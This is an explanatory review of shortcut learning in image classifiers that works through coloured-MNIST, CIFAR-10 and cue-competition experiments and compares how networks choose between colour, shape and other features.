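# Shortcut and causal features in neural networks: what experiments with coloured digits show

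## How coloured-digit datasets set a shortcut against a core feature

Shortcut learning happens when a model learns to predict labels from a property of its inputs that correlates with the right label in the training data but not elsewhere. The models here are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights. Training tunes these weights until the outputs match the labels on a collection of example inputs. Researchers often study shortcut learning with coloured versions of MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They paint each digit in a colour that depends on its label, so that a network can predict the label from either colour or shape, and then check which one the network uses.

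*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual illustration, a hypothetical network that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert. Classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels gives a low training error, but it misclassifies a cow on a sandy beach.

### Why ordinary test accuracy cannot tell the two rules apart

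Researchers normally test a trained network on images held back from training. They split the data at random, so the held-back images have the same mixture of cows, camels and backgrounds as the training images, and a network that relies only on the grass scores equally well on both sets. In the thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) calls success on such a test in-distribution generalisation. Success on data from any other source or mixture is out-of-distribution generalisation, and only a test of this kind can show that the network relies on the grass.

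*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-layer network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were always at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify these images, and held-back images with the same layout, by shape, number of white pixels or location. When the experimenters moved the objects to other corners, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that the network had learned location. The people who set the task intended shape to be the answer, but nothing in the training images indicated this.

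Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, point out that if each digit has its own colour in the training images, many decision boundaries separate those images perfectly, whether by shape, colour or a mixture of the two. They expected a network to rely on colour because colour is simple to extract.

### The terms

A *feature*, or cue, is a property of the input that can be used to predict the label, such as a digit's colour or shape. The *core feature* is the one the task is meant to be about. In these datasets, it either determines the label or keeps the same relation to it throughout the training and test data. A *shortcut feature* predicts the label in training but fails to predict it on the shifted test data. Many papers use "invariant" or "causal" instead of "core", and "spurious" or "bias" instead of "shortcut".

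An *environment* is a part of the data in which the shortcut has one fixed correlation with the label. For example, photographs from a country where 80% of cows stand on grass could form one environment, and photographs from a country where 90% do could form another. *Ordinary training*, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the training images from all environments and adjusts the weights to minimise the average error.

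A network might prefer one feature over another because it is more predictive or because it is more available. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines the *predictivity* of a feature, for a two-class problem, as the probability that the feature alone gives the right label, so 0.5 is worthless and 1 is perfect. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input, whatever its predictivity. Predictivity can be calculated from the dataset alone, but availability also depends on the network and is harder to determine.

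### The binary version

Arjovsky and colleagues built their Colored MNIST to make ordinary training fail. For each image they proceeded as follows:

1. Assign a preliminary label from the digit: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
3. Draw a colour code by flipping the final label with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
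4. Paint the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because the colour copies the final label, after the flip. Colour therefore still predicts the label correctly on most of the images where the flip has made the label disagree with the digit. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, draw this as a causal graph in which the shape determines the true label, a random flip turns that into the observed label, and the observed label and the environment together determine the colour. This literature calls shape the causal feature because shape is a cause of the label, while colour is an effect of it.

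A rule that uses only the shape is right whenever step 2 left the label unchanged, so it scores 75% in all three environments. A rule that uses only the colour scores 80% in the first training environment and 90% in the second, or 85% on the pooled training data if the two are equal in size. It scores 10% in the test environment.

Could a cleverer rule use both? Once the final label is known, the label flip and the colour flip are independent, so the pooled training images fall into four groups:

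| | Colour right | Colour wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Shape right** | 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% | 0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25% |
| **Shape wrong** | 0.25 × 0.85 = 21.25% | 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75% |

The two cues disagree on 32.5% of the images, and on those colour is right about 65% of the time. The most accurate rule therefore always follows colour, and it scores 85%. Shape can affect how confident the prediction should be, but not which label to choose. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, get the same result after reducing each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. With labels coded as +1 and −1, the predictor with the smallest average squared error on the training environments gives about ±0.89 when the cues agree and ±0.31 when they disagree, and its sign always matches the colour cue. In the test environment it is wrong 90% of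 the time, and its squared loss is 0.985, nearly double the 0.5 from a constant output of zero.

Real networks come close to the colour-only rule, but don't match it exactly. Under ordinary training, the networks of Arjovsky and colleagues averaged 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment, where random guessing would give 50%. The same procedure on greyscale images, which have no colour to exploit, gave 73.5% and 73.0%, just under the 75% ceiling. No rule that uses only colour and digit can be expected to beat 85% in training, so the networks trained on coloured images probably exceeded it by fitting individual images, including those with flipped labels. A network would score about 17.1% on the test environment if it followed shape on about a tenth of the images where the cues disagree, and colour on the rest. Colour therefore decides most cases, but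 shape still has some influence.

Guo and colleagues made a three-colour variant in which one parameter sets how strongly colour predicts the label in training. The colour-only rule scores 66% in training at the weakest setting they tabulate and 92.5% at the strongest. About a third of the way up the range, it overtakes the shape-only rule, which scores 75%. On the test, the colour-only rule scores 20% at every setting. Networks given ordinary training at three of the stronger settings scored between 25% and 30% on the test, again a little above the colour-only rule.

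### The ten-class version

Kim and colleagues had published a different coloured MNIST a year earlier. Their network has to identify all ten digits, and no labels are flipped. They assigned each digit a distinct mean colour, then coloured each training image by drawing from a normal distribution around its digit's mean. The smaller the variance, the stronger the bias. The colours of different digits overlap least at a variance of 0.02, the smallest they used, and most at 0.05. For each test image they picked the mean colour at random from the ten, whatever the digit, so colour carries no information about the label.

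In that design, every training digit has its own colour, apart from some noise. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) added exceptions by pairing each digit with one colour, giving between 95% and 99.5% of the training images the paired colour, and spreading the rest evenly over the other nine colours. An image with its digit's paired colour is *bias-aligned*, and an image with any other colour is *bias-conflicting* because its colour is paired with a different digit. If red is paired with 3, a red 3 is aligned and a red 7 is conflicting. At the 99.5% setting, 300 of the 60,000 training images are conflicting. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023), which uses a dataset of the same kind, notes that recognising the digit is the only valid rule that classifies both kinds of image correctly.

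The dataset has as many colours as digits and pairs each digit with one colour, so the two features can swap roles. If an experimenter trains the network to predict the colour instead of the digit, the digit becomes the shortcut.

The two datasets pose different problems, as the scores of the single-feature rules show. The ten-class scores are what a rule would get in the 99.5% setting if it never misread a digit or a colour.

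| Dataset and rule | Training images | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, colour only | 85% | 10% |
| Binary, shape only | 75% | 75% |
| Ten-class, colour only | 99.5% | 10% with colours assigned evenly; 0% on conflicting images |
| Ten-class, shape only | 100% | 100% |

### When using the shortcut is statistically right

In the binary version, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so a learner trained to minimise training error should use it. Guo and colleagues state that this is why the labels are flipped: without the flips, no correlation with colour could be stronger than the correlation with shape. Failure at test time does not by itself show that the network is biased towards colour, since any procedure that found the most accurate rule for the training data would fail in the same way.

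Kamath and colleagues show that the chosen rates determine which cue is stronger. They kept the same colours and digits but lowered the label noise to 10% and let colour disagree with the label in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training environments. This makes shape the stronger signal, so the best predictor for the training data follows shape whenever the cues conflict.

In the ten-class version, shape predicts the label perfectly. Colour is at best equally predictive, and slightly less so once there are conflicting images, so a network that still relies on colour cannot be doing so because colour predicts better. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, begin their analysis with this distinction. They say that existing theory could explain reliance on a shortcut when the core feature is only partly informative,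 but that those explanations "fall apart" when it is fully predictive. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) lists two corresponding hypotheses, that the core feature predicts too little and that trained networks have a simplicity bias. Networks with this bias tend to prefer simple functions of the input to complex ones, even where the complex ones predict better.

In the binary version, colour is more predictive than shape, and *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) notes that it is also much easier to learn. The dataset therefore cannot be used to tell these hypotheses apart, since a network that follows colour may do so for its predictivity, its availability or both.

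Label noise, rather than the number of classes, distinguishes the two designs. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) describes a five-class version in which the digit still predicts the label 75% of the time. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses two classes and flips no labels. Digits 0 to 4 are red in 95% of cases and digits 5 to 9 in 5%, while the test set has the colours in equal shares. All of these datasets are called coloured MNIST or something similar, so a result "on Colored MNIST" is hard to interpret without knowing how often the digit alone predicts the training label.

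The difference also complicates formal definitions of a shortcut, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) says the field has yet to agree on one. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires a spurious feature to carry information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, and to carry none during deployment. Colour in the ten-class version fails the first condition because the digit already determines the label. Colour in the binary version meets the first condition but fails the second, because it is still highly informative at test, with the correlation reversed. Kim and colleagues require colour and label to share much information in training and almost none at test, which fits their own dataset but also excludes the binary version. The looser definition given earlier, a feature that predicts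 the label in training and misleads or fails under the shifted test, covers both versions.

### How to measure reliance on a feature

The simplest measure is accuracy on a decorrelated test set, in which colour and digit are unrelated. Nam and colleagues use a set with equally many images of every digit in every colour, which they call the unbiased set. A network that uses only shape loses no accuracy on it, while one that uses only colour scores 10%.

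A second measure is accuracy on only the conflicting images in that set. It is stricter because the colour-only rule scores zero, whereas a network that has learned nothing still gets about 10% by chance. On the full decorrelated set, the two would have the same accuracy. The reversed test environment of the binary version also distinguishes them, since 10% accuracy is evidence that a network follows colour, while 50% could mean that it has learned nothing.

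With ten colours, a tenth of the decorrelated set is aligned, so accuracy on that set is one tenth of the aligned accuracy plus nine tenths of the conflicting accuracy. For ordinary training on 99.5% aligned images, Nam and colleagues report 35.3% accuracy on the decorrelated set and 28.2% on the conflicting images, which implies close to 100% on the aligned ones. With 95% aligned images, the figures are 77.6% and 75.2%, which again implies close to 100% on the aligned images, so nearly all the errors in both cases are on images whose colour suggests the wrong digit.

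Accuracy on aligned images is worth reporting too, because a network can raise its accuracy on conflicting images while still using colour, by avoiding whichever digit the colour suggests. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) reports both, and finds that one correction method beats its rivals on conflicting images but does much worse on aligned ones.

A third measure is the drop in accuracy from shuffling one feature across the images while keeping the other in place. In the binary task with the training correlations, shuffling the colours lowers the accuracy of the colour-only rule from 85% to 50% and leaves the shape-only rule at 75%. Shuffling the digits instead lowers the shape-only rule to 50% and leaves the colour-only rule at 85%. The advantage is that the same test works for both features, and a network that uses both will show a drop each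 time.

All three measures need a control, because a network may also do badly on conflicting images if it never learned to recognise digits well. The greyscale network of Arjovsky and colleagues is one such control. Nam and colleagues instead train a second network on data in which colour and digit are unrelated.

Hermann and colleagues correct for the fact that some use of a shortcut can be optimal. They compute how closely a network's decisions track the shortcut compared with the core feature, then subtract the same quantity for the statistically best classifier. The excess is the network's shortcut bias. A network that followed colour on every image of the binary Colored MNIST would therefore have a shortcut bias of zero, even though it would get nine in ten test images wrong.

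## Experiments that exchange the roles of colour and digit

In the ten-class coloured MNIST, an experimenter can exchange the roles of colour and digit by using the colour as the label. Networks do not perform equally well on the two tasks, so they do not rely equally on every feature that correlates with the label.

### The swap on digits and on photographs

For each task, Nam and colleagues trained networks on biased data and controls on unbiased data, then tested them all on decorrelated images. Their digit-task score after biased training matches the one they list for training sets with 99% aligned images, so they probably used that setting for the swap, with about 600 conflicting images out of 60,000. The networks were small, with three hidden layers of 100 units, and trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training images).

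They repeated the swap on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs of objects in ten categories. They applied one of ten distortions to each photograph and paired each category with one distortion, so a network could learn to name either the object or the distortion. One version of the dataset uses effects such as snow, fog, changed contrast and JPEG compression. The other uses types of noise and blur, with "no distortion" as the tenth option. For the photographs they used ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image.

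| Dataset | Core feature | Shortcut | Accuracy after biased training | Accuracy after unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Coloured MNIST | Digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| CIFAR-10, first set | Distortion | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |
| CIFAR-10, first set | Object | Distortion | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| CIFAR-10, second set | Distortion | Object | 98.64% | 99.80% |
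| CIFAR-10, second set | Object | Distortion | 21.07% | 79.65% |

Training on the biased set caused about three extra mistakes per 10,000 images when the label was the colour, but reduced accuracy by almost half relative to the control when the label was the digit. The results on photographs followed the same pattern, with an even larger loss of accuracy in the case where the bias was harmful.

The correlation is equally strong in both directions, so its strength cannot explain the difference. The ten digits are about equally common, so if 99% of the 3s are red, about 99% of the red images are 3s. In both tasks, therefore, the shortcut alone predicts the training label correctly about 99% of the time, and the core feature does so every time.

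The network that scored 50.34% had still learned something about digits, since it scored 44.8% on conflicting images, where a colour-only rule would score zero. The networks trained to name objects scored only 14.2% and 12.1% on conflicting photographs, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Adding more conflicting images to the training set improved the scores only gradually. When 95% of the training images were aligned, the object networks still scored only 45.2% and 41.3% on the decorrelated sets, little more than half the controls' scores.

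Nam and colleagues also varied how easy the shortcut was to recognise. In the coloured digits, each colour was drawn from a normal distribution around a fixed shade, and they tried standard deviations from 0.05 down to 0.005. Accuracy on decorrelated images barely changed, staying between 49.7% and 51.0%. In the photographs, they varied the severity of the distortions across four levels. Object accuracy fell from 35.4% at the mildest level to 22.7% at the most severe in the first set, and from 32.0% to 20.7% in the second. A more severe distortion is easier to recognise, but it also makes the object harder to see, so the experiment changes both features at once.

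Some of the figures for the milder distortions are also inconsistent. At the mildest level of the first set, the reported accuracy is 44.2% on conflicting images and 35.4% on the full decorrelated set. Nine tenths of the full set is conflicting, so 44.2% accuracy on those images would give at least 39.8% overall. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the size of each step is uncertain.

### Malignant and benign bias

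Nam and colleagues call a bias *malignant* if training on the biased data lowers accuracy on decorrelated images, compared with training on unbiased data. They call it *benign* if accuracy does not fall. Colour is a malignant bias for a network trained to identify digits, and the digit is a benign bias for a network trained to identify colours.

Taken literally, the definition doesn't allow even small losses in accuracy. When the distortion was the label in the first photograph set, the error rate more than quadrupled, from 0.38% to 1.66%. Nam and colleagues still count this as benign, which is reasonable compared with a fall in accuracy from 80% to 23%, but then "benign" and "malignant" describe a difference of degree. The terms also apply to a whole training set-up rather than to a feature, because the same colours are malignant for one task and the core feature for another.

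In their interpretation, a bias is malignant when the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature. This would be circular if the only evidence that colour is easier were that networks misuse it, but the control networks give some separate evidence. Trained on data without any shortcut, they identified colours with 100.0% accuracy and digits with 96.4%, and distortions with over 99% and objects with about 80%. In all three datasets, the feature with the higher control accuracy was the one that harmed performance when it served as a shortcut. Final accuracy is only a rough measure of ease, however, because a network could learn one feature quickly but imperfectly and another slowly but completely.

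*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) tests the same idea by keeping the core feature and replacing the shortcut. Its images are "dominoes", with one picture above another. The bottom picture is the core feature, and the top picture is an additional cue that the experimenters blank out at test time. They built three pairs of datasets, each with an easy and a hard version of the top picture. When the top picture was harder to learn than the bottom one, accuracy with the top blanked out stayed above 98%. When it was easier, accuracy mostly fell to about 50%, which is chance for two classes. In one dataset, where the easy cue was a small white patch on the characters of one class, accuracy was about 69% and varied more between runs, so an easier shortcut does not always displace the core feature completely.

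*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that fairly small amounts of bias in the training set raised accuracy on a fair test set. It conjectures that the easy pattern helps gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of the weights, to reach a better solution. If so, the effect of a bias depends on its strength as well as on which feature is easier, and a helpful correlation can become harmful as it gets stronger.

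### How the losses change during training

Nam and colleagues tracked the training loss separately for aligned and conflicting images to find out whether the network used colour from the start or began using it later, since the final scores do not show this. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right label, so it is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one.

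When the digit was the label and colour was the shortcut, the loss on aligned images quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only after the loss on aligned images had reached that level. When the roles were exchanged, so that colour was the label, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable. The experiments with photographs showed the same contrast.

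The initial rise in loss on conflicting images is a sign that the network is using the colour rule. An untrained network gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 10%, so its loss is about 2.3. If the network were merely slow to recognise digits, its loss on conflicting images would stay near that value. But a network that has learned that red means 3 gives a red 7 a high probability of being a 3 and a very low probability of being a 7. If the probability of 7 is 0.1%, the loss is about 6.9. The near-identical curves in the swapped task suggest that the network never went through a comparable phase of using digits to predict colours.

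Nam and colleagues relate this to earlier work in which networks learned common patterns before they fitted randomly labelled images, and they use the difference in timing in a method for correcting the bias. The order of learning is an observation about these networks that still needs an explanation.

### How strong the colour correlation has to be

The swap compares the two roles at only one correlation strength. In *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*, Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022) kept the digit as the label and varied the strength to find where colour becomes malignant. They trained a convolutional network on Biased-MNIST, in which the background is coloured instead of the digit. A parameter ρ sets the share of training images that have the colour paired with their digit. At test time ρ is 0.1, so colour and digit are unrelated.

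For each trained network, the researchers measured how often its predictions matched the digit and how often they matched the colour. At lower values of ρ, the predictions almost always matched the digit, on both training and test images, and matched the colour only as often as the colour agreed with the digit. This reversed quickly as ρ neared the top of its range. At ρ = 0.999, the predictions matched the digit in only about 10% of test images and the colour in nearly all of them.

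The table gives the accuracy of ordinary training at the four strongest settings, which Barbano and colleagues took from the creators of the dataset. The number of conflicting images is based on a training set of 60,000. The last column is calculated from the accuracy, assuming that every mistake follows the colour.

| Aligned images in training | Conflicting images | Accuracy on decorrelated images | Conflicts in which the network follows colour |
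|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 600 | 89.1% | 12% |
| 99.5% | 300 | 72.1% | 31% |
| 99.7% | 180 | 33.4% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 60 | 10.4% | almost 100% |

The network begins to follow colour in most conflicts somewhere between 99.5% and 99.7%. The outcome is also unstable in that region, with a standard deviation of 12 points in the score at 99.7%, compared with 2 points or less at the other settings. Even the small change from 99.0% to 99.9% removes nine tenths of the images from which the network can learn that colour is sometimes wrong.

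The threshold for a malignant bias depends on the definition. Training on unbiased data gave 99.2% accuracy. When the correlation between colour and label was 99.0%, accuracy was already about ten points lower, which makes colour malignant by Nam and colleagues' definition. Barbano and colleagues conclude from the curve that a bias is malignant only if it is easier to learn than the core feature and correlates strongly enough with the label. An easily learned feature can therefore be harmless if the training data contain enough exceptions to the correlation.

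No value of ρ is a general threshold, because the correlation needed to make colour dominant varies a great deal from one set-up to another. With 99.0% of images aligned, the network of Nam and colleagues scored 50.3%, compared with 89.1% here. With 99.5% aligned, the scores were 35.3% and 72.1%. The two experiments differ in both the type of network and where the colour appears, so the comparison does not identify the cause of the gap.

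Barbano and colleagues also define the "biasness" φ of a network, which corresponds to the last column of the table. If the network makes no other errors, its predictions agree with the colour on all the aligned images and on a share φ of the conflicting ones, so the overall agreement is ρ + φ(1 − ρ). When they tracked φ during training, it was higher for stronger correlations, and the network relied on colour most in the early epochs. With weaker correlations, the network could later move away from the colour rule. This fits the loss curves of Nam and colleagues.

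An experiment with photographs of faces exchanges the roles of gender and age, rather than colour and digit. One training set contains women under 30 and men of 40 or over, and another contains the opposite combinations. A network trained on the first set and tested on the second scored 59.9% at identifying gender and 54.3% at identifying age. In the other direction, the scores were 57.8% and 48.9%. Each feature seems to do harm when the task is to identify the other, so exchanging the roles does not always make a large difference. The scores for the two tasks are not directly comparable, because the gender task has two classes while the age task has twelve age ranges and noisier labels, and there are no control networks trained on unbiased data.

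### Swaps in the binary version

In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) made a counterpart to the binary Colored MNIST, called MCOLOR, in which colour is the core feature. They picked a colour at random, let it determine the label, and then flipped the label with probability 0.15. They chose a digit shape that agreed with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 70% in the other and 10% at test time.

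In MCOLOR's two training environments combined, colour is right 85% of the time and shape 75%, the same as in the original dataset, which Lin and colleagues call CMNIST. The shares of images on which both cues are right, only one is right, or neither is right are also the same, so the two datasets' training data cannot be told apart without environment labels. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for any pooled distribution in which the shortcut is related to the label, some other choice of core and shortcut features could have produced the same data.

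Ordinary training ignores the environment labels, so it should produce the same kind of network on both datasets. Lin and colleagues report training accuracies of 86.4% on CMNIST and 86.3% on MCOLOR, but test accuracies of 14.5% and 80.1%. The test accuracies differ because colour usually predicts the wrong label in the CMNIST test set and the right one in the MCOLOR test set. Colour is the better predictor in both training sets, so this swap, unlike the one in the ten-class version, gives no evidence that colour is easier to learn.

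Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, added two versions in which shape is the better predictor in the pooled training data, right 85% of the time compared with 75% for colour. The core feature is shape in InverseCMNIST and colour in InverseMCOLOR. In all four versions, the shortcut is right only 10% of the time at test. They found that ordinary training did well when the core feature was colour, the simpler one, and worse when it was shape.

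To compare the four scores, let *a* be the share of conflicts between colour and shape in which the network follows shape. Assume that it follows both cues whenever they agree. In the CMNIST test, the two cues are both right on 0.75 × 0.10 = 7.5% of images, only shape is right on 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5%, and only colour is right on 0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5%. The expected accuracy is therefore

0.075 + 0.675*a* + 0.025(1 − *a*) = 0.10 + 0.65*a*.

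The same calculation for the other versions gives the formulas below.

| Version | Core feature | Shape right, colour right in pooled training data | Test accuracy of ordinary training | Formula | Implied *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | Shape | 75%, 85% | 0.37 | 0.10 + 0.65*a* | 0.42 |
| MCOLOR | Colour | 75%, 85% | 0.85 | 0.85 − 0.75*a* | 0 |
| InverseCMNIST | Shape | 85%, 75% | 0.67 | 0.10 + 0.75*a* | 0.76 |
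| InverseMCOLOR | Colour | 85%, 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.65*a* | 0 |

The first two rows have the same pooled training data, so *a* should be the same in both, apart from random variation between runs. But the CMNIST score implies that the network followed shape in about 42% of conflicts, while the MCOLOR score implies that it never did. With *a* = 0.42, a network would score about 0.54 on MCOLOR instead of 0.85, and with *a* = 0 it would score 0.10 on CMNIST instead of 0.37.

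The last two rows contradict each other even more. A network that scored 0.67 on InverseCMNIST would score about 0.26 on InverseMCOLOR, but the reported score is 0.75. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the standard deviation is only 0.01 or 0.02 for every score except the one on CMNIST, where it is 0.10.

The results of Lin and colleagues do not have this problem. Their CMNIST score gives *a* = (0.145 − 0.10)/0.65 ≈ 0.07, and their MCOLOR score gives *a* = (0.85 − 0.801)/0.75 ≈ 0.07. Both values imply that the network follows colour in about 93% of conflicts, as one would expect from indistinguishable training data.

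### What could have produced the inconsistent scores

If the training data are the same, the difference probably came from the choice of settings or of when to stop training. Pezeshki and colleagues do not state in their appendix how they made these choices for the four-version comparison. For their main experiment on the original Colored MNIST, they describe a strict protocol in which both the training data and the validation data (the images used to choose settings) have colour correlations of 0.8 and 0.9. They contrast this with Arjovsky and colleagues, who used the test environment to choose their model.

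Ordinary training scored 10.0% under the strict protocol, which corresponds to *a* = 0. This is the accuracy on the worst group of images, whereas the four-version comparison gives average accuracy. However, a colour-only rule would score 10% on either measure because it is wrong equally often for both labels. The result *a* = 0 agrees with the MCOLOR score of 0.85 but conflicts with the CMNIST score of 0.37.

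One possible explanation is that the selection in each version used some information about which feature was core. Networks trained with different settings, or stopped at different times, can follow shape to different degrees. Choosing the network that did best on shifted data would favour a high *a* in the two versions where shape is the core feature and an *a* of zero in the two where colour is. The four scores fit this pattern, but the paper does not confirm this explanation.

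Selecting networks on ordinary validation data would not have this effect. In the inverse versions, following shape gives the right answer on 85% of such data, so selection would favour networks that do this, and the chosen network should do well on InverseCMNIST and badly on InverseMCOLOR. Stopping every network early, before it had learned much about shape, could explain the 0.75 on InverseMCOLOR but not the 0.67 on InverseCMNIST.

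This matters most for the inverse pair, which could have been the clearest test of a preference for colour in the binary version. Shape is the better predictor there, so a network that still followed colour would be using the more available feature even though it gives lower training accuracy. The InverseMCOLOR score suggests that ordinary training produces such a network, while the InverseCMNIST score suggests that it produces one that mostly follows shape. Training accuracy would help decide between them, since a colour-only rule gets 75% of the pooled training labels right and a shape-only rule gets 85%, but the comparison includes only test scores. Each of the four figures may be correct for the network that produced it, but together they cannot be used to measure how strongly a single training procedure favours colour.

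The best evidence for the asymmetry is therefore the ten-class swap of Nam and colleagues, in which the labels change but the predictivity of the core and shortcut features stays the same. It does not show which property of colour makes it easier to learn. A single pixel of a stroke shows its colour, while recognising a digit depends on the arrangement of many pixels and on allowing for differences in handwriting. Exchanging the labels does not change these differences. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* points to the large share of the variation between images that colour accounts for, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) to the shorter description that colour needs. Both explanations predict that colour will be a harmful shortcut and that the digit will not, so the swap cannot distinguish between them.

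## Experiments with competing cues of equal or graded strength

Swapping the roles of colour and digit compares the two features without controlling what makes either easy to learn. Experiments on cue competition put several features into the same images, set how well each predicts the label, and test the trained network on images where the features point to different labels. Some also change how large, noisy or deeply hidden a feature is without changing how well it predicts the label.

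### Cues that predict the label equally well

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built Trifeature, a dataset of 100,000 images. Each image shows a single object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and tilted by up to 45 degrees. To make two features compete, they selected training images in which those features always went together. If the pair was shape and colour, for example, every triangle might be red and every red object a triangle, so either feature gave the right label every time. Texture varied independently.

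The experiments used two convolutional networks, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50, and measured the outcome by *linear decoding*. This means freezing the trained network and training a linear classifier to identify a feature from the activations in one of the upper layers. Colour was almost perfectly decodable from an AlexNet trained on the shape–colour pair, and shape much less so. When the pair was shape and texture, shape was more decodable. In some layers, the less decodable feature was even harder to decode than before training, although it predicted every label.

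The same order, colour before shape before texture, already held in networks with random weights. An experimenter could therefore have predicted which feature would dominate in each pair without training a network. Two correct predictions are limited evidence, since each pair had only two possible outcomes and the experiment never compared colour with texture directly. In addition, decodability measures what information a network contains, which may differ from what its output depends on.

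Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, measured the network's output itself, with four cues at once. Their images, from the DSprites dataset, show a simple symbol on a black background. In training, colour, scale, shape and orientation all changed together across three classes, so one class might contain only small red squares at one angle. They then tested the network on every combination of the cues and scored it four times, each time treating a different cue as the right answer. A network that follows colour alone scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each other cue, because each other cue matches colour in a third of the combinations.

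The researchers compared a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how to combine them. In all three, colour scored near 100%, far above any other cue. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3% for every other cue, while the ResNet-20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out of the matched cues, scale ranked first. The ranking was stable over ten random initialisations.

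Scimeca and colleagues estimated how hard each cue is to learn by finding the narrowest ResNet-20 that could learn it with less than 1% training error. They also took networks that followed a given cue, disturbed their weights by increasing amounts and retrained them on the matched images. The amount of disturbance needed before a retrained network stops following its cue measures the size of the cue's *basin of attraction*, the region of weights from which training leads back to that cue.

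| Cue | Rank in networks' choices | Parameters needed to learn it | Rank by size of basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1,200 | 1 |
| Scale | 2 | 4,600 | 3 |
| Shape | 3 | 17,600 | 2 |
| Orientation | 4 | more than 273,000 | 4 |

Ranking the cues by parameter count gives the order in which networks choose them, while ranking them by their basins puts shape ahead of scale. Counting parameters within one family of networks is a crude measure of difficulty, but the counts differ by a factor of more than 200, so the positions of colour and orientation in the ranking do not depend on small differences.

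On photographs of faces, with two classes per cue, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated as colour had. None of the three could explain the networks' perfect accuracy on the matched faces, so the photographs probably contained another cue that the dataset does not label.

Scimeca and colleagues let the position of the symbol vary at random. In *DiagViB-6*, Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021) made position one of the competing cues and found it a stronger cue than colour. They drew MNIST digits with six adjustable properties: position, hue, lightness, scale, shape and texture. They used each property in turn as the label and paired it with each of the other five as a perfectly correlated second cue, with three classes per property. A ResNet-18 used position as a shortcut whatever the label was, and never used texture as one. When shape was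 the label and hue the second cue, accuracy on images where the two conflicted was 0%. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, instead used hue as a shortcut for position, so the order was not the same in every network.

Eulig and colleagues noticed that the two accuracies for any pair of cues added up to about 100%. If a network scored near zero on shape when hue was the shortcut, it scored near 100% on hue when shape was the shortcut. They relate this to features competing for the network's capacity, but perfect correlation between the cues would produce the pattern anyway. If every 4 is red and every red digit is a 4, the shape and hue tasks have identical training images and differ only in their class names. When shape and hue conflict in an image, the network follows one or the other, so it classifies that image correctly for only one of the two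 tasks.

A role swap is therefore informative only if the training set contains exceptions. In Nam and colleagues' experiment, about 1% of the images showed which feature the labels followed. When cues compete without exceptions, the experiment measures which feature a network uses by default. A role swap measures how easily a few exceptions overturn that default.

In DiagViB-6, the default was easy to overturn. When 5% of the training images broke the link between hue and shape, accuracy on the conflicting combinations rose from 0% to 98%. With the same share of exceptions, Nam and colleagues' small network reached only 75% on conflicting images, but it had to distinguish ten digits instead of three.

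Exceptions were less effective when they left some combinations out. With scale as the label and hue as the shortcut, Eulig and colleagues added whole combinations of the two until the training set contained six of the nine. Hue alone could then predict scale only half the time. Accuracy on the three missing combinations rose from 1% with perfect correlation to only 53%. A moderate correlation can therefore greatly reduce accuracy if the test images combine features in ways that never occurred in training.

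### Two pictures in one image

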